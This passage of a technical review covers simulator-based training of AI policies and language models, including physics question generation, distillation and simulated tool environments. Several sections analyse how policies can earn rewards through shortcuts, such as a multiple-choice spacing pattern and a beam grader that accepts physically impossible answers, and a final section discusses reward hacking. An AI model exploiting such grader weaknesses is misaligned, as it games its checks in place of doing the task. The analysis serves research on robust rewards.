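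The researchers tested this version on a simulated humanoid and four-legged robot, each on flat and rough ground, with four amounts of costly data for each combination. It beat PPO trained on costly data alone in 14 of the 16 settings and was never clearly worse. With the smallest amount of costly data, for the humanoid on rough ground, it matched PPO trained on 16 times as much.

They also trained a real robot arm to pick up a cube, with real attempts taking the place of costly simulator calls. Each update used four real attempts, and each run had 80 updates. The starting policy, trained in simulation, succeeded 40% of the time. Further training on real attempts alone raised this to 55%, and adding the control variate raised it to 91.7%. These are averages of only three runs, but the worst run with the control variate (90%) beat the best run without it (70%). The correlation was about 0.6,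 which in theory removes only about a third of the variance, so the size of the improvement is surprising and more runs would be useful.

### Pooling data, or choosing a simulator

A simpler approach is to train on the costly and cheap samples together. In the example, pooling the four costly scores with thousands of cheap ones would give an average close to 7.5, which would keep most of the cheap simulator's bias. DARC, an intermediate approach, trains classifiers to recognise transitions from the cheap simulator that would be unlikely in the costly one, and lowers the reward for them.

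Both approaches did very well on the four-legged robot, where a policy trained only in the cheap simulator already worked in the costly one, and they often gained more than the control variate. On the humanoid, where such policies transferred poorly, they either showed no clear gain over PPO trained on costly data alone or did worse. PAR, another method that corrects cheap rewards, also improved on PPO in 14 settings, but adding costly data didn't always help it. The control variate is therefore the cautious choice when the designer doesn't know how good the cheap simulator is.

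Other methods choose which simulator to run next. *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2025) trains several policies on different random subsets of recorded data. Before each round, the algorithm estimates how much each simulator's results would reduce the uncertainty about which policy is best, and divides this by the simulator's cost. If a less accurate simulator would provide 0.02 units of information at a cost of 1, and a more accurate one 0.5 units at a cost of 10, the more accurate one is the better choice because it provides 0.05 units per unit of cost rather than 0.02. When no simulator offers enough information for its cost, the algorithm uses the most accurate one.

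On HalfCheetah, the only task tested, this approach did better at every budget than using only the cheapest or only the most accurate simulator. A simple schedule that split the budget equally among the simulators, using them in order from least to most accurate, came close when the budget was large but fell well behind when it was small.

Such a ranking assumes that one simulator is better than another everywhere, which Agrawal and McComb point out is often untrue of low-compute models. For example, a model calibrated for smooth airflow may be accurate for some shapes but wrong for those that cause turbulence. Their method, ALPHA, trains a separate policy for each model and compares the changes the policies would make to the current design. If a low-compute model's policy would move the design in roughly the same direction as the accurate model's policy, ALPHA usually uses the low-compute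 model for that step. The two directions can differ by up to 90 degrees at the start of training, and the allowed angle shrinks to zero by the end. In a test on designing an eight-rotor aircraft, ALPHA reached good designs more directly than a method that used the models in a fixed order.

### Learned simulators and simulated tools

A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after an action. Developers usually train it to assign a high probability to recorded outcomes, which isn't quite the same as training it to predict accurately. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds a stage of reinforcement learning with GRPO that rewards each prediction according to how closely it matches the recorded next state. These recordings keep the world model's predictions close to the real environment, but only for situations similar to those in the data.

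In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter language model was trained to predict the next state of text games, with a reward of 1 if the whole prediction was correct. Its accuracy rose from 52% to 66%. The 66% average combines 83% accuracy when the action changed nothing with 40% when it changed something. A policy learns mainly from actions that have effects. If the errors are independent, the model would predict five such changes in a row correctly only about 1% of the time.

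Video prediction has a similar weakness, because a model can get fairly low error by repeating the previous frame. Wu and colleagues' model did this in 48.6% of its predictions for a robot arm before reinforcement learning and in 9.9% afterwards.

Language models can also imitate the software tools that an AI agent calls, such as a weather service or a shop's order system. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the open model Qwen3-8B for the whole environment. The model generates the tasks, simulates the user and the tools' replies, and grades the agent's attempt. The only outside material is a collection of descriptions of real tools.

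They argue that the replies don't have to be true. An agent can learn to choose the weather tool, enter the right city and report the result even if the temperature is invented. The same training can't teach the agent how a particular tool really behaves, for example which requests it rejects.

The judge is given more information than the agent, including the user's goal and the tools the task should require. On 410 attempts whose correctness was mostly known in advance, it accepted 93% of the right ones, and 72% of the attempts it accepted were right. Together with its overall accuracy of 87%, this implies that it accepted about 16% of the wrong ones, so J is about 0.77. The researchers made many of the wrong attempts by deliberately altering correct tool calls, so this value of J may not hold for a policy that has trained against this judge for a long time.

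The simulation's only link to real tools during training is their descriptions. The evidence that it works comes from separate benchmarks. When the agent was also Qwen3-8B, its score on tasks with several rounds of conversation rose from 39.9 to 46.4. A competing method, which uses stronger models to write environments as code, reached 44.5 and took 170 hours to train, compared with 30 with the simulation. The gains were smaller on simple requests, and Tang and colleagues expect the simulation to become less reliable when tasks involve many tools and long conversations.

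## Using a simulator to write training questions

A simulator can also produce an answer key. The designer sets up a physical situation, runs the simulation once, and records a result, such as the speed of a block after three seconds. The policy then answers a written question about the situation, and the oracle compares each answer with the recorded value in a fraction of a second. The simulator therefore runs once per question rather than once per attempt. With eight attempts per question, 6,400 questions need 6,400 simulations instead of 51,200, and later training runs can reuse the key.

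Using a simulator to write training questions works only if the reward designer can fix the situation in advance. For example, a policy that designs brackets produces a new shape in every attempt, so a stored result can't show how much that shape bends.

Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) develop the idea into a method called Sim2Reason in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*. They wanted to train language models on mechanics, which has far fewer checkable questions than mathematics. They first tried giving the models a simulator as a tool, but the models often failed to write working simulation code.

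### From a random scene to a question

Sim2Reason describes situations in a small language with three levels. A *body* is a single object, such as a block. An *entity* is a group of bodies joined in a way that makes physical sense, such as a block hanging from a pulley, with marked points where other entities can attach. A *scene* is a random selection of connected entities. The language varies only properties that affect the motion, so it changes the mass of a hanging block but not the length of the string.

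Each body has two templates, one in MuJoCo's code and one in English. A program fills in both with the same numbers, so the text matches the scene that MuJoCo simulates. MuJoCo then records quantities such as velocity, force, energy and string tension over time.

Some simulations run past the situation described in the question. For example, a block may slide along a table until it hits a pulley, and its motion afterwards depends on details the question doesn't mention. The program detects such events by moving a window along the recorded acceleration. If any reading is at least five standard deviations from the window's mean, the program discards the recording from the start of that window onward. Suppose a window holds 99 readings of 2 m/s² and one of 50 m/s². The mean is 2.48 m/s² and the standard deviation is 4.78 m/s², so the reading of 50 m/s² is almost ten standard deviations from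 the mean.

The program then picks a body, a quantity and a moment at random, and writes one of three kinds of question:

- A *numeric* question gives all the values and asks for a result, such as a block's velocity after 3 seconds.
- A *reverse* question gives the result and asks for a missing value, such as the block's mass.
- A *symbolic* question replaces the numbers with letters and asks for a formula.

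Reverse questions need care because the result doesn't always determine the missing value. For example, a block on a frictionless slope reaches the same speed whatever its mass, so the mass can't be worked out from the speed.

An early draft of *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* includes a numeric question about several objects colliding on a level table. The solver must find the velocity, after 5.44 seconds, of one of two blocks joined by a spring. The simulator's answer is 0.8802 m/s, so under the published version's 5% tolerance, the oracle accepts anything from 0.836 to 0.924 m/s.

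The policy only reads and answers written problems, as in training on maths, and never sees the simulation itself. The university's announcement, *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations* (Lindahl, 2026), inaccurately describes models that learn "through observation and interaction" in a virtual world.

The answer key can also conflict with the question's assumptions. Textbook circuit problems often include an ideal diode or switch, which a circuit simulator only approximates. *SPARC* (2026) describes a system that uses a simulator to answer circuit questions. It attributes 21.7% of the system's failures on a set of simulation-generated questions to the simulator's limitations, and 10.6% on another set. Using a simulator to write the key therefore doesn't remove this problem.

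### Filtering out shortcuts

A question with a correct answer key can still reward incorrect physical reasoning. Prabhudesai and colleagues illustrate this with a block on a movable wedge. Suppose the block has a mass of 1 kg, the wedge has a mass of 3 kg and a slope of 45 degrees, and all surfaces are frictionless. A horizontal force pushes on the wedge's vertical back, and the question asks for the wedge's acceleration. The block can slide along the slope, so each object affects the other's motion. A weak model may treat them as a single 4 kg object and divide the force by 4.

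| Force | Correct acceleration | Shortcut | Reward for the shortcut, with a 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 N | 4.31 m/s² | 5.00 m/s² | 0 |
| 35 N | 8.60 m/s² | 8.75 m/s² | 1 |
| 39.2 N | 9.80 m/s² | 9.80 m/s² | 1 |

At 39.2 newtons, the push is exactly strong enough to keep the block from sliding, so the two move as one object. A policy trained on this question can earn the reward without learning how to handle a sliding block.

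To find such questions, the program simulates simplified versions of each scene, removing one entity at a time or replacing a joint with a rigid connection. If any simplified version gives the same answer as the original, the program discards the question, which removes about 15% of them. In the wedge example, the filter would remove the question with 35 newtons only if it also treated answers within 5% of each other as the same.

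The simplified scenes need their own simulator runs, so the method uses more than one run per question. But a designer can write many questions about one scene and check them all against the same runs.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes a similar check for questions meant to require several documents. A model tries to answer each question from one document at a time, and the pipeline rejects the question if any answer is right.

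### Results on real physics problems

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models for 200 steps on about 6,400 numeric questions. They trained Qwen3-30B for 100 steps because its answers were about five times as long. The training used no real physics problems. The table gives the percentage of questions each model solved before and after training on three sets: new simulated questions, 512 textbook problems, and 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad.

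| Model | Simulated | Textbook | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8 → 12.5 | 31.9 → 39.5 | 5.7 → 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 → 16.3 | 44.5 → 46.3 | 10.7 → 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.0 → 17.0 | 49.3 → 51.7 | 16.1 → 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9 → 21.9 | 50.6 → 53.9 | 19.8 → 25.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.8 → 17.4 | 53.9 → 59.0 | 35.6 → 40.0 |

The 32B model also improved on five other tests. Its largest gain was on the mechanics questions in JEEBench, which come from an Indian engineering entrance exam, where its score rose from 34.4% to 52.3%. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute this to how closely those questions match the simulated scenes. On the other four tests, two in physics and two in mathematics, the model gained between 1.7 and 4.4 points. Olympiad mechanics questions also resemble the simulated scenes, but the model gained only 5.4 points on them, so something else may have contributed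 to the JEEBench result. For example, after training, more of the model's answers may have been in a form that the JEEBench grader accepts.

They tested the design choices on the 3B model, which started at 5.7% on the Olympiad problems:

| Training questions | Olympiad score |
|---|---|
| Reverse | 5.8 |
| Symbolic | 7.5 |
| Numeric, without the shortcut filter | 7.1 |
| Numeric, with the filter | 13.2 |
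| 17,000 human-written maths problems | 10.0 |
| Maths problems and simulated questions together | 10.4 |

Removing the shortcut questions, which were 15% of the total, surprisingly increased the gain fivefold. One possible reason is that they may have made up much more than 15% of the questions the model learned from. The 3B model solved under 5% of the simulated questions at the start, so most groups of attempts would have earned no reward. Sim2Reason discards such groups and samples more questions, as DAPO does. A weak model is more likely to solve a question that has a shortcut, so shortcut questions would have been more likely to be kept.

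### How much the gains show

All five models improved on the Olympiad problems, but the test had only 77 questions. The 3B model solved about six more questions after training, and Qwen3-30B about three more. For a model that solves 40% of such problems, the choice of 77 questions alone gives its score a standard error of up to 5.6 percentage points. The before-and-after comparison is more precise than this because each model answered the same questions both times. The improvement across all five models is also some evidence that the gains are real, but the results aren't independent, because the models are closely related and took the same test.

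Results also changed between versions of the experiment. In the early draft, the 7B model gained only 1.3 points on the Olympiad problems, compared with 4.3 in the published version, and its textbook score fell by 2.4 points. A 72B model, which appears only in the draft, gained 5.3 points on the Olympiad and lost 3.9 on the textbook. A difference of two or three points between training sets could therefore be due to chance.

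Much of the improvement doesn't seem to depend on physics. Training on maths problems raised the 3B model's score by 4.3 points, compared with 7.5 points for simulated questions. Among models that started from Qwen2.5-32B, two that other researchers had trained on maths problems scored 24.7% and 25.5% on the Olympiad, and the Sim2Reason model scored 25.2%. Prabhudesai and colleagues also compare their Qwen3-30B, which scored 40.0%, with a model of the same size that other researchers had trained on more than 5,000 physics problems from olympiads and textbooks. That model scored 38.6%, a difference of about one question. The result is still useful because the simulated questions required no human-written answers.

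All the models come from the Qwen family, in which even random rewards have raised maths scores, so any reinforcement learning on mechanics questions might have produced the gains. The 3B comparisons are some evidence against this, because the runs with reverse questions or without the filter gained little. Training a model from another family would be a better test.

*Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) did this for computer-generated logic and assignment puzzles, which need no simulator. Both a Qwen model and a Llama model of about 3 billion parameters did better on three maths competitions after training on the puzzles. But each competition has only 30 or 40 questions, and there was only one training run per model.

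### Problems outside the simulator's range

Prabhudesai and colleagues argue that the models also improved on problems that the simulator's scenes can't represent. Their example asks for the speed a rocket needs to escape both the Earth and the Sun, which the simulator would need a new kind of entity to represent. The 32B model chose the right answer in none of eight attempts before training and in four of eight afterwards.

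This is weak evidence, because random guessing among the question's four options would get at least four of eight right about 11% of the time. The trained model also recalled a standard figure for the Sun's escape velocity in its printed solution, instead of computing it from the ratios in the question. The 4.4-point gain on MATH-500 is better evidence that the training affected more than simulated mechanics, because it amounts to 22 of 500 questions. The gain could come from more careful arithmetic, better-formatted answers or longer reasoning.

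Extending the range of scenes may be fairly easy. The researchers asked a language model to build three exam problems that the description language couldn't yet express. It succeeded with all three, after minor corrections, when it added new entities to the description language, but with only one when it wrote MuJoCo code directly.

### Reward or supervised training?

If the answer is already known, the designer can also train the model to imitate correct answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried this with 200,000 solutions written by stronger OpenAI models. Imitation lowered the 32B model's Olympiad score from 19.8% to 15.9%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 25.2%. They suspect that imitation moved the model too far from its starting point and made it lose general skills.

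Supervised training did much better on images. In *Synthetic Physics as Supervision*, Swastik R and Natesha B V (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that accepts images and text, on 14,597 simulated scenes. In the accompanying data release, *PhysSim VLM Dataset*, MuJoCo simulates colliding objects, unstable piles and projectiles, while PhiFlow simulates liquids. In one example, the model sees seven frames of two spheres approaching each other and has to predict that they will collide at 0.78 seconds. The training text gives this answer with a short explanation, both derived from the simulator's records.

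Supervised training on the scenes raised the model's score on PhysBench, a test with 9,786 questions about real images and videos, from 40.7% to 47.6%. Adding GRPO with rewards from the simulator raised it to 47.7%. The first gain is well outside sampling error, but the second amounts to about ten questions. GRPO helped with questions about relationships between objects, which the training scenes didn't cover. Because GRPO followed supervised training, the experiment doesn't show how much it would have achieved alone. The whole process cost less than $30.

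*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) compares GRPO with supervised training on simulated towers of blocks. The model correctly judged whether a tower was stable 94.3% of the time after GRPO and 96.9% after supervised training. On the task with the largest difference, it scored 17.3 out of 20 after GRPO and 19.9 after supervised training. Neither method produced skills that carried over reliably to new tasks.

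The type of supervision may explain why imitation helped with images but hurt on Olympiad problems. In the vision study, the model learned short answers from the simulator. In Sim2Reason, the model learned to copy other models' long solutions, which could have disturbed its own way of reasoning. Judging a tower from a picture also takes little reasoning, so the answer alone teaches the model most of what it needs.

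A model can also help write the answer key for questions about images. In *Scaling Spatial Reasoning in MLLMs through Programmatic Data Synthesis* (2025), a language model writes a short program for each question to compute the answer from the simulator's data about the scene. This allows more varied questions than fixed templates, but a mistake in the program puts a wrong answer in the key.

### Turning documents into simulators

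Sim2Reason depends on an existing physics engine, which limits it to subjects that have one. *K2-Horizon* instead uses language models to write new simulators from technical documents. One AI agent reads a document and designs a task, including the available actions, what the policy can observe and how to score the result. A second agent writes the simulator. The policy might, for example, run tests on a chemical process before it changes the settings.

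Each task then has to pass several checks. The simulator must run correctly, give the same results when repeated, and not expose its hidden values to the policy. A strategy that uses only the visible information must also score higher, by a fixed margin, than doing nothing and than acting at random. This last check rejects tasks in which observation doesn't help or any action earns a high score. If a task fails, the agents get a limited number of chances to repair it.

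These tasks don't save simulator calls, because the policy's actions determine what happens next, so every attempt needs its own simulation. This matters less if the simulator is a small, fast program.

The checks also don't establish that the simulator matches the real process. A chemical simulator could get the effect of temperature backwards and still pass all of them, and the policy would then learn to cool a reaction that needs heat. Comparing the simulator with recorded data would only partly help. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) tested model-written simulators of business workflows on questions about what would happen if something changed. Accepting every simulator that reproduced the recorded history let through 207 wrong answers, while a stricter set of tests let through 5. A policy constantly changes things when it experiments with a simulator, so it depends on predictions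 that a match with past records doesn't check.

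## What a model keeps when the simulator is removed

*Distillation into weights* means training a model's weights, or parameters, on a simulator's results so that the model can answer without calling the simulator. In Sim2Reason, for example, the models never run the physics engine that generated their questions. A distilled model can answer in seconds when a simulation would take hours, but how reliable the answer is depends on what the model has stored.

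### Answers, procedures and laws

Take a horizontal beam 2 metres long, with a support at each end and a weight of 3 units hanging 0.9 metres from the left end. The left support carries 1.65 units and the right one 1.35. A model trained on this result could have stored:

- the *answer*, which is just the numbers 1.65 and 1.35 for this particular beam;
- a *procedure* for similar beams: multiply the weight by its distance from the left end and divide by the length to get the load on the right support (3 × 0.9 / 2 = 1.35), then give the rest to the left one;
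- the *law* behind the procedure: the forces on a beam at rest balance, and so do their turning effects (force times distance) about any point.

Test questions can show whether a model has kept a stored answer, the procedure or the law. A stored answer is useless for a beam with a different length or weight, but the procedure and the law still work. The procedure fails when the supports move. If the supports are a tenth of the beam's length in from each end and a weight W hangs at the right-hand tip, balancing the turning effects about the left support requires the right support to push up with W × 0.9/0.8 = 1.125W. The left support must then hold the beam down with 0.125W, whereas the procedure would give W at the right support and 0 at the left.

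A model can pass a test on unfamiliar cases without having stored the underlying law, because some other procedures also work on a very wide range of cases. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that accurately predicted the orbits of planets, even in solar systems absent from its training data. The researchers then had it predict the forces behind the motion and looked for a formula that fitted those predictions, but the formula they found made no physical sense.

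*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that the amount of history a model receives can determine what it learns. The model fitted an ellipse when given a long record of past positions, but learned Newton's law of motion when given only the last two. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse, but they give the planet's position and velocity, which are enough to apply Newton's law. Fitting an ellipse works for ordinary orbits but would fail if, for example, a passing star disturbed the planet. A good test therefore breaks an assumption that the model's procedure relies on, or has the model predict a different quantity that the same law determines.

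### Learning when to call the simulator

Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting While Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer science questions directly when it can and to call a simulator when it can't. They wrote question templates for mechanics, diffusion equations, climate and epidemiology, filled them with random values, and computed the answers with a simulator for each subject. These questions are multiple choice. They also used two public benchmarks of maths and science problems, for which the tool is Python code. The method has four steps:

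1. Give the model a question and a correct sequence of tool calls, and have it write a solution from the results.
2. Train the model to write that solution without tools.
3. Sample several direct answers to each training question. Label the question easy if the share of right answers is above a threshold, and hard otherwise.
4. With a prompt that allows tools, train the model to answer the easy questions directly and to call the tools on the hard ones.

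Steps 2 and 4 each have a *loss*, a number that training tries to reduce. Both losses use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target text, so they fall as the model becomes more likely to write that text:

L₁ = −E[log π(y | x, no tools)]

L₂ = −E_easy[log π(y | x, tools allowed)] − E_hard[log π(t | x, tools allowed)]

Here x is the question, y the written solution, t the sequence of tool calls, and π the probability under the model. E is the average over all questions in L₁, and over the easy or hard ones in L₂. Training minimises L₁ + L₂ and sorts the questions again at the start of each pass through the data. When Lyu and colleagues alternated between the two losses instead, accuracy on easy questions dropped. They think this is because knowledge learned under one prompt doesn't fully carry over to another.

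Neither formula contains a reward, because the model imitates text based on the simulator's output. Open-ended tasks have no single right solution to imitate, so the simulator also ranks several of the model's own proposals. An extra loss then makes the better proposal in each pair more likely. On one such task, dividing a budget for pandemic measures among California's counties, the share of acceptable plans made without tools rose from 17.5% to 41.3%.

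The table gives the percentage of questions with definite answers that the model got right. The average includes the two public benchmarks.

| Questions | Original, no tools | Original, forced to use tools | Trained, no tools | Trained, free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 26.8 | 59.3 | 56.1 | 64.2 |
| Diffusion | 20.8 | 61.7 | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| Climate | 39.2 | 77.5 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
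| Epidemiology | 18.9 | 57.8 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
| Average of all six | 30.2 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 66.1 |

The trained model without tools scored slightly higher on average than the original model with them, but this doesn't mean the weights are more accurate than the simulators. On the four new subjects, the answer key came from the simulators, so a model that used them perfectly would score 100%. The original model's scores with forced tool use mostly reflect how poorly a small model calls tools and interprets the results.

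Without the tools, the trained model scores under 2 points lower on climate (2 of 120 questions) but 23 points lower on epidemiology (21 of 90). The size of the input is a likely reason. A climate question typically depends on a place, a year and an emissions scenario. An epidemiology question comes with daily data for 58 counties over four weeks, and may ask on which day new intensive-care cases peak.

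Lyu and colleagues split the questions at random, so the test questions share templates with the training questions. The scores show that the model can handle new values, so memorized answers can't fully explain them. But the scores can't show whether the model learned the underlying law or only a procedure for each template.

The multiple-choice format also allows a shortcut. One diffusion question offers 60, 66, 72 and 78 as options, and another offers 144.82, 159.302, 173.784 and 188.266. In both, the first option is correct, and the gap between neighbouring options is exactly a tenth of it. A model that learned this pattern could find the correct answer without any physics. Asking for the number without giving options would rule out this shortcut.

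Training reduced the model's tool use from 91% to 52% of questions, but its choices about when to use tools were often poor. It called the solver on only 47% of the diffusion questions it couldn't answer alone, and it called the simulator on 48% of the epidemiology questions it could answer without it.

### Exact rewards for beam problems

*BeamPERL* (Hage and Buehler, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning teaches a model the law, using 189 beams that include the one with 3 units of weight. The beams all have a support at each end and cover every combination of three lengths, three weights and 21 positions. A symbolic solver, which works with exact formulas, computed the forces on the supports, and a language model phrased the question about each beam in four ways, giving 756 questions.

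Hage and Buehler used GRPO to train a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, giving it four attempts per question. Two thirds of the reward depended on the forces and one third on the format. They trained only a small set of added parameters, so two modest graphics processors were enough.

The 24 test problems used a length, a weight and positions absent from training. Four had one weight, eight had several weights, and twelve had moved supports. Hage and Buehler report a 66.7% improvement for the best version saved during training, which amounts to solving five problems on the first attempt instead of three. They chose that version by its results on these same problems, which makes it look better than it would on new ones.

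Results on beams with several weights kept improving during training. Results on beams with moved supports peaked after 80 to 120 training examples and then declined, while the training reward stayed roughly level. The reward couldn't reflect the decline because no training beam had moved supports. Accuracy on maths competitions also fell late in training, after a small early gain.

Hage and Buehler conclude that the model learned a procedure for beams supported at the ends rather than the law. The results with several weights fit this conclusion, because the procedure works for each weight separately and the resulting loads can be added together.

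The results with moved supports are harder to interpret. In one failure that Hage and Buehler print, the supports stand a tenth of the way in from each end and the weight hangs in the middle. Each support carries half the weight. The procedure for end supports gives the same answer, so a model that merely applied it would have been right. Instead, the final version drifted into meaningless text in several languages. Hage and Buehler had left out GRPO's limit on the size of each update and its penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, so the breakdown may come from unstable training as much as from the missing law.

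One of the answers printed as correct is clearer evidence. For a weight of 13 units, the best version gives a force of 6.175 downward at one support and 6.825 upward at the other. These forces can't balance, because the downward total, including the weight, is 19.175 and the upward total is only 6.825. The oracle compares only the two numbers in the final boxes, in any order, so it accepted the answer. The solver was exact, but the check built on it could still reward a physically impossible answer.

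### Transfer to unseen materials

*Mat-Pref* (Leung, Kim and Park, 2026) tested transfer on a larger scale. Its 10,837 questions concern crystals in which one element replaces another. For example, which element should replace the strontium in strontium titanate to give the most stable compound: barium, calcium, lead or cadmium? The reference answer, calcium, comes from a public database of density functional theory (DFT) calculations, which approximately solve the quantum mechanics of electrons. Other questions are about the *band gap*, the energy an electron needs to carry current.

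Leung and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on eight families of crystal structures and held out three others. They first trained the model to imitate explanations that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after being given the right answer. They removed the numerical values from these explanations, so the model had no simulator outputs to repeat. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

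| Model | New materials, familiar families | Unseen families | Unseen property of familiar materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 21.9 | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, without this training | 43.8 | 45.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation | 44.9 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 65.2 | 71.6 | 60.0 |

The last column covers band-gap questions about materials the model had seen in training only in stability questions. The model had trained on band gaps of other materials, so the property itself wasn't new.

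Leung and colleagues trace the higher score on unseen families to band-gap questions, which happened to involve easier elements in those families. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the model handles unfamiliar crystals better. On stability alone, the model scored 71.2% on familiar families and 69.9% on unseen ones, so what it had learned carried over almost completely. A Llama model trained the same way had similar results.

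The model probably kept rules of thumb about the size and charge of atoms, since it doesn't carry out a quantum calculation when it writes a short explanation. It scored only 47.8% on band gaps in familiar families, though on just 23 questions. Many of those questions involve transition metals, whose electrons often don't follow such rules.

Leung and colleagues also argue that the model could already produce the right answers after imitation, because at least one of eight attempts was right about 90% of the time. Eight random guesses among four options would also include the right one 90% of the time, so this figure is little evidence that the model was doing better than guessing.

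### When distillation pays for itself

Distillation costs money at the start and saves it on each later question. If training uses n simulations at a cost of c each, the training itself costs T, and each later question saves s, distillation breaks even after

N = (n × c + T) / s

questions. Suppose a designer runs 2,000 simulations at $0.50 each and spends $50 on training. (Mat-Pref's whole pipeline cost less than $50, but its simulations already existed.) If the model replaces the simulator completely, each question saves $0.50, and N is $1,050 / $0.50 = 2,100. This ignores the cost of running the language model, which is needed either way.

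When s equals c, the formula simplifies to N = n + T/c. If the simulator is expensive, the break-even point N is only slightly above n, the number of training simulations. If each run costs a tenth of a cent, N is 2,000 + 50,000 = 52,000 questions, and distillation is rarely worthwhile.

Lyu and colleagues' model still called the simulator on 52% of questions on average. A model that does this saves only $0.24 per question, which raises the break-even point to 4,375 questions.

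The trained model called the simulator on 42% of climate questions, so removing it would save $0.21 per question at the same price per call. It would also add 1.7 wrong answers per hundred questions, so removal is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs less than about $12.50. In epidemiology, removing it would save $0.32 per question but add 23 wrong answers per hundred, which lowers the limit to about $1.40.

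### What the calculation leaves out

The model copies the simulator's errors. The diffusion question whose options run from 144.82 to 188.266 seems to be an example. A substance with a concentration of 75 fills a line 4 cm long, and the ends are held at 88 and 4. The question asks for the steepest concentration gradient after 50 seconds. The standard formula for early diffusion gives (75 − 4)/√(π × 0.0009 × 50) = 188.8 at the right-hand end, close to the option 188.266. But the answer key gives 144.82, perhaps because the solver used a coarse grid. Training on this question therefore teaches the model to choose 144.82 over the more accurate 188.266.

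Sorting questions by difficulty offers little protection against a solver that makes the same mistake every time. A model can learn the solver's wrong answers, so the sorting would label those questions easy, and calling the solver would only repeat the mistake. By contrast, when Lyu and colleagues added noise to the training solutions, the model stayed accurate as long as it could call tools, because it treated the affected questions as hard.

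The errors can also accumulate across successive approximations. Lyu and colleagues' climate and epidemiology simulators are neural surrogates, so the language model approximates an approximation. In Mat-Pref, some answer keys depend on energy differences smaller than the typical error of DFT.

Simulators also change. If an engineer corrects a solver, every later call uses the correction, but a distilled model gives the old answers until someone reruns the simulations and retrains it. In the worked example, distillation would never be worthwhile if the simulator changed more often than once every 2,100 questions.

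A distilled model answers questions outside its training range as fluently as those within it, and gives no warning. A simulator is also valid only within a limited range, but an engineer can check the inputs against its known limits. The distilled model's weights don't come with a list of limits to check against.

Finally, nobody can audit the model's answers. One of Lyu and colleagues' training solutions gives the temperature of the town of Ewo in 2068 as 27.6925°C. The figure came from a simulator call that the solution doesn't mention. The model learns to state precise figures that nothing has computed, and a reader can't tell a well-learned figure from an invented one. A real call leaves a record of its inputs and outputs, so anyone can rerun it. Models that write equation solvers avoid this problem because people can inspect the program.

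### Calling the simulator when a question arrives

*SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the simulator and leaves the language model untrained. It writes long answers about climate, epidemics and city traffic. The model first drafts five answers without the simulator, and the system splits them into separate claims. A claim counts as uncertain if the drafts give it little support, and a language model judges whether the simulator could check it. The system then turns the question into simulator inputs, rejects inputs outside the valid range, and runs the simulator. The language model uses the results to correct claims that are both uncertain and checkable.

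SimulRAG produced 30.4% more true claims per answer than simpler ways of giving a model the same simulator results, and the share of claims that were true was 16.3% higher. Checking 45% of the claims scored within 3.6% of checking all of them. Checking fewer claims reduces calls to the language model, but the simulator still runs once per question.

With GPT-4o, 85% of the claims in SimulRAG's long answers about climate were true. Short answers written directly after a simulator call reached 97%, but contained half as many true claims. A short answer is better for someone who needs a single number.

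SimulRAG also copies the simulator's errors, because its prompt tells the model to treat the results as completely accurate. But the record of the call makes an error easier to find, and any correction to the simulator takes effect at the next question. The model can also give the simulator wrong inputs. About 5% of 600 test calls needed a retry, mostly because the model had used the wrong variable names. The range check can't catch an input that is valid but doesn't match the question.

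Asking a model to imagine a simulation is a poor substitute for running it. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with agents that predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model became 1.2 points less accurate when it used its own predictions. When the environment corrected only the predictions of whether each action was possible, the model's accuracy rose by 5.2 points, and two larger models gained 2.1 and 2.3 points. The corrections added information that was missing from the models' own predictions, which restated what they had already learned.

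The choice therefore depends on the use. A website that gives rough temperature projections for thousands of towns could use a distilled model, because it answers many similar questions and small errors do little harm. A city planning a flood barrier should run the simulator, because it has few questions, a mistake would be expensive, and engineers will want to check the calculation.

A designer can also have the distilled model propose solutions and use the simulator to test the promising ones. On Lyu and colleagues' open-ended tasks, training reduced the average number of tool calls per question from 7.21 to 2.70 for climate and from 2.80 to 0.42 for epidemiology. The trained model still produced a higher share of acceptable proposals than the original model did when forced to use the tools (49% versus 29% for climate, and 56% versus 23% for epidemiology).

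## Does automatic checking make a reward safe to optimise?

A reward is safe to optimise if the policy keeps improving at the intended task however long training continues. The argument that automatic checks provide such a reward has four premises:

1. A program applies the same rule to every attempt, so a policy can't persuade it to accept a wrong one.
2. An attempt that passes the check meets the specification.
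3. The specification captures what the designer wants.
4. What the policy learns by passing the check carries over to new tasks.

### The case for automatic checks

Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate the risk of reward hacking. A learned judge's score is the correct score plus some error, so the policy can raise its reward either by giving better answers or by finding answers that the judge overrates. They conclude that a sufficiently capable policy will eventually break any fixed judge, but that a compiler or proof checker can't be exploited in this way.

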